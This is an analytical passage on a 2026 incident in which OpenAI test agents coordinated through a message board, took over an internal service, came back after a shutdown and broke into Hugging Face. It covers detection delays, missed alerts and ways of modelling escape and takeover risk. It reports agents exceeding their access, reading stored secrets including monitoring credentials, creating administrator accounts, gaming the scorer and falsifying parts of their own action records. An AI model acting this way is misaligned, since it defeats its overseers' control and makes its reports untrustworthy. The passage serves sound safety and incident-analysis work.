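Unapproved access ---June 26---> Control of a service ---July 5---> Restored
  |          ^                                                         |
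  |          +------------------------ July 8 -------------------------+
  | July 11
  v
Hugging Face breached ---July 13---> Internal access only ---July 19---> Stopped
```

The states describe OpenAI's test environment and not any single agent. Different agents, and even different models, carried out different steps.

| Interval | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First message to first sighting by staff | May 12 – May 26 | 14 days |
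| First sighting to first alert | May 26 – June 27 | 32 days |
| First alert to partial shutdown | June 27 – July 5 | 8 days |
| Restart to relapse | July 7 – July 8 | 1 day |
| Relapse to break-in at Hugging Face | July 8 – July 11 | 3 days |
| Break-in to lockout by Hugging Face | July 11 – July 13 | 2 days |
| Relapse to the alert that ended the runs | July 8 – July 19 | 11 days |
| That alert to the first stopped run | July 19 | 5.6 hours |

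The one-day relapse may have taken about three hours, counting from the first transcripts METR studied. Those transcripts cover only agents that used the message board, so other agents may have started earlier in the day. Some agents were already running on July 6, when three attempts to reach outside addresses failed. An estimate of the relapse hazard per calendar day would therefore differ from one that counted only the time when ExploitGym agents were running.

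After the relapse, OpenAI had about 76 hours to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. If its staff had needed 5.6 hours to respond, as they did on July 19, the alert would have had to arrive by about 11 p.m. on July 10. It came eight and a half days after that. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a run if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a serious alert. But even a one-hour response would have extended the deadline for the alert by only four and a half hours, so slow detection mattered far more than slow response.

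The slow response on July 19 did matter. Less than three hours after the alert, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Within four hours they had full control of one of the underlying machines, and they created a new administrator account shortly before staff began stopping the runs. A one-hour response would have come before all of this. The intervention window can last days at one stage of an incident and a couple of hours at another.

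OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have been early enough even with a slow response. But OpenAI judged its own system afterward, when it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if people act on it, and on June 27 people let the run continue.

### Detection delays in other incidents

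Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion much sooner than OpenAI did. On Thursday, July 16, it wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If the week began on Monday, staff detected it about 43 to 58 hours after the first confidential data leaked.

This was still too slow to stop the agents from spreading, since they had administrator access to several clusters by early Sunday. Several of Hugging Face's security tools had produced signals, but according to noze's summary, nobody raised their priority or connected them in time. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

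Few other incidents from 2026 have published dates for both the event and its detection. OpenAI took 54 days to detect its agent's activity on the Australian statistics portal. In the "continue" incident, where a researcher was working directly with the agent, detection took twelve minutes. These delays differ by a factor of more than 6,000, so an average would be of little use for predicting the next one. A model would need separate distributions of detection delay, at least for agents that a person is using directly and for large test runs that nobody is watching.

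The published delays are also minimums, because each one starts from the earliest step that investigators could confirm, and they may later confirm an earlier one. OpenAI has found that agents first wrote a file to its shared service on April 20, more than three weeks before the first message.

### Whether the missed chances were independent

OpenAI staff had at least two chances to stop the sequence before July 5. They saw the message board in May and again on June 27, and the runs continued both times. On July 5 they acted, but they treated the problem as a compromised service and restarted the tests two days later.

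Staff noticed the first signal, network monitoring produced the alert on June 27, a crash led to the one on July 5, and unusual activity involving access rights triggered the one on July 19. These sources do not obviously share a blind spot, and each of them worked. The repeated failure was in deciding what the signals meant. OpenAI writes that new kinds of agent behavior don't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incidents, and that responding to them can take several specialist teams. Someone who sees a message board as a curiosity in May will probably see it the same way in June.

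The missed chances probably did depend on one another, but the sequence is weak statistical evidence of it. If people had a 50% chance of letting the run continue each time, the probability of two misses in a row would be 25% if the misses were independent and 50% if they were completely dependent, which is only twice as high.

Dependence between the decisions could also have helped OpenAI. If the responders on July 5 had known what the internal team saw in May and what their colleagues found in June, the earlier misses would have made their decision easier. Standard dependence formulas assume that one failure never makes another less likely, so they cannot represent an organization that learns from its misses. OpenAI plans to centralize incident response so that it can learn in this way.

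The agents may also have affected later chances of detection. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it studied. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These statements are hard to reconcile unless METR's transcripts and the monitors' logs are different records. In the cases METR saw, agents were trying to fool the automated grader, not people, but a monitor that read the same records would have been misled too.

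### What the three methods would capture

A Markov model can represent the return to unapproved access, but the five-stage simulation that Ozer and colleagues built after this incident cannot, because it passes through each stage only once. The hazards are hard to estimate because there were only two escalations. Agents had unapproved internet access for about 31 days before they took over the service and, after the relapse, for 3.2 days before they broke into Hugging Face. Two escalations in 34 days give an estimated hazard of about 0.06 a day, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.007 to 0.21.

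The second wait was almost ten times shorter than the first. This could be chance, because two waits with the same constant hazard differ by a factor of ten or more about 18% of the time. But there is good reason to think the hazard had risen. According to OpenAI, the agents that set up the new message board in July came from a model it had trained while the old board and the unapproved internet access were still available. Rebuilding the service erased the old messages but did not change what the model had learned.

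A semi-Markov model with a single "restored" state would not capture this either. The analyst would have to add a state for a restored service with experienced agents and give it a higher hazard of relapse. Leftover material from earlier runs needs similar treatment. On July 19, agents running on a different model found such material and used it to regain administrator access without repeating the earlier steps.

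Dynamic event trees are well suited to modeling the human decisions in the incident. An analyst could split the tree on June 27 into a branch where staff stop the run and one where they don't, and then estimate how many hours of warning each later alert would give. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, agents tried to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times less often when they were given the software and instructions that its customers' agents normally get. The result is preliminary, but it shows that researchers can estimate some branch probabilities by running the agents again.

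The event tree would still have included the message board only if someone had thought of it. A tree written in April would probably have included an agent attacking the service, but not supposedly isolated agents finding one another on the message board and dividing up the work.

Discrete-event simulation is the best method for representing the number of agents and the day of the week. The break-in began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face cut the agents off on the Monday. All three of OpenAI's alerts also fell on a weekend. That would happen about 2% of the time if alerts were equally likely every day, but this is weak evidence because the pattern was picked out after the fact. A simulation can include slower weekend responses with a single rule, whereas a semi-Markov model does not normally account for the date.

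A simulation would also have to let the agents influence one another. On July 11, after one agent showed that a way in worked, the share of active agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Agents deciding independently, each with a fixed hazard, would not have produced such a jump. The attack also sped up. By noze's count, Hugging Face recovered 1,135 actions from July 10 and 7,677 from July 11.

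The message board grew more slowly than a simple epidemic model would predict. In the first three hours 53 agents posted, but only 23 more did in the next three. Much of the later growth came when OpenAI launched more agents on July 10 and 11, so an analyst who fitted a contagion rate to the total of 1,200 would mistake new launches for spread.

An accurate simulation would include attacks that end for reasons unrelated to oversight. Activity declined on July 12 partly because the runs ended for an unrelated reason. A model that attributed the whole decline to Hugging Face's defenders would overestimate how well they interrupt an attack.

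### The limits of a single case

For most purposes the incident counts as a single observation, because the 1,200 agents read the same messages, ran on two models and shared one badly isolated service. It also gives little information about the final step, permanent loss of control. The agents spent about 17.5 days in the two worst stages, controlling an internal service or having broken into another company, without reaching that step. Taken alone, that rules out only a hazard above about 0.17 a day, which is higher than the 0.1 a day in the invented example.

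The incident is known because it escalated, and the 22 in Bouke's audit have the same selection problem. If 5 of every 100 unapproved sequences escalated into a public incident, and companies published all of those but only 1% of the ones they stopped, about 84% of published sequences would have escalated, although the true rate would be 5%. OpenAI published the events of May only after the July break-in led it to look back.

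Early accounts of the incident also left out the missed chances to intervene. In late July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) still listed the date on which OpenAI realized its models were responsible as unknown. Willison's timeline of August 7 omits the sighting in May and the alert on June 27, both of which appear in OpenAI's later report. Anyone who had coded the incident from the early accounts would have recorded far fewer failed interventions. Failed interventions are probably also undercounted for many incidents that never got a long report.

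### A security failure or a warning

Some security specialists see the incident as an ordinary failure. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls it a failure of security operations, not "an AI capability result". OpenAI isolated the agents from one another but gave them all access to a shared component connected to the network. Security engineers have assumed for decades that someone will eventually break out of any sandbox, and plan further defenses for when that happens.

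SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also calls the techniques mundane but says the autonomy was new, because an agent linked the steps without supervision. On this view, AI makes attacks cheaper and faster without changing their basic nature.

Others treat the incident as a warning. OpenAI describes it as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorization, and expects criminals to use such groups deliberately. Fortune ran a commentary by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner under a headline that called the hack "just a matter of time" and a sign of a blind spot in AI policy. Schneier writes that there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company.

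The two views lead to different modeling choices. Bouke's escape hazard has two factors, what the agent tries and what the environment allows. Horatau focuses on the second, and much of the evidence supports him. The agents relied on one shared service and on credentials that people had left exposed, and a better design might have stopped them whatever they tried.

OpenAI fixed the known flaws on July 5 and 6, but within two days the agents had found other ways out, some through previously unknown flaws. They also got into Hugging Face's systems, which were not a careless test setup. Forlini reports that most of their roughly 17,600 recovered actions failed. The attack succeeded because the agents could keep trying after so many failures. If each new model makes more attempts and finds more flaws, a company can't measure the environment's security once and keep using the result.

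Attacks fell sharply under OpenAI's normal instructions. This is a problem for a purely security-based reading because the drop came from changing how the agents behave, not from better isolation. The drop is also a problem for the most alarming interpretations. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that those with impossible tasks could fool the scorer. The agents had misunderstood the scoring. OpenAI was not checking how they reached their answers, and they could have passed with answers they already had.

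The incident went through several stages that people worry about. Agents gained unapproved access, created footholds (responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made), spread to another organization and came back after a shutdown. None of the reports of the incident describes an agent trying to prevent people from stopping it. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, some decided to wait for the service to recover, and one told the others that its access no longer worked.

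The incident was probably a deviation, the mildest degree on the scale that Stix and colleagues use, though it was expensive to clean up. People could stop the agents within hours once they decided to. The EU's criterion, whether people can "reliably" shut a system down, is harder to apply because the July 5 shutdown worked for only two days.
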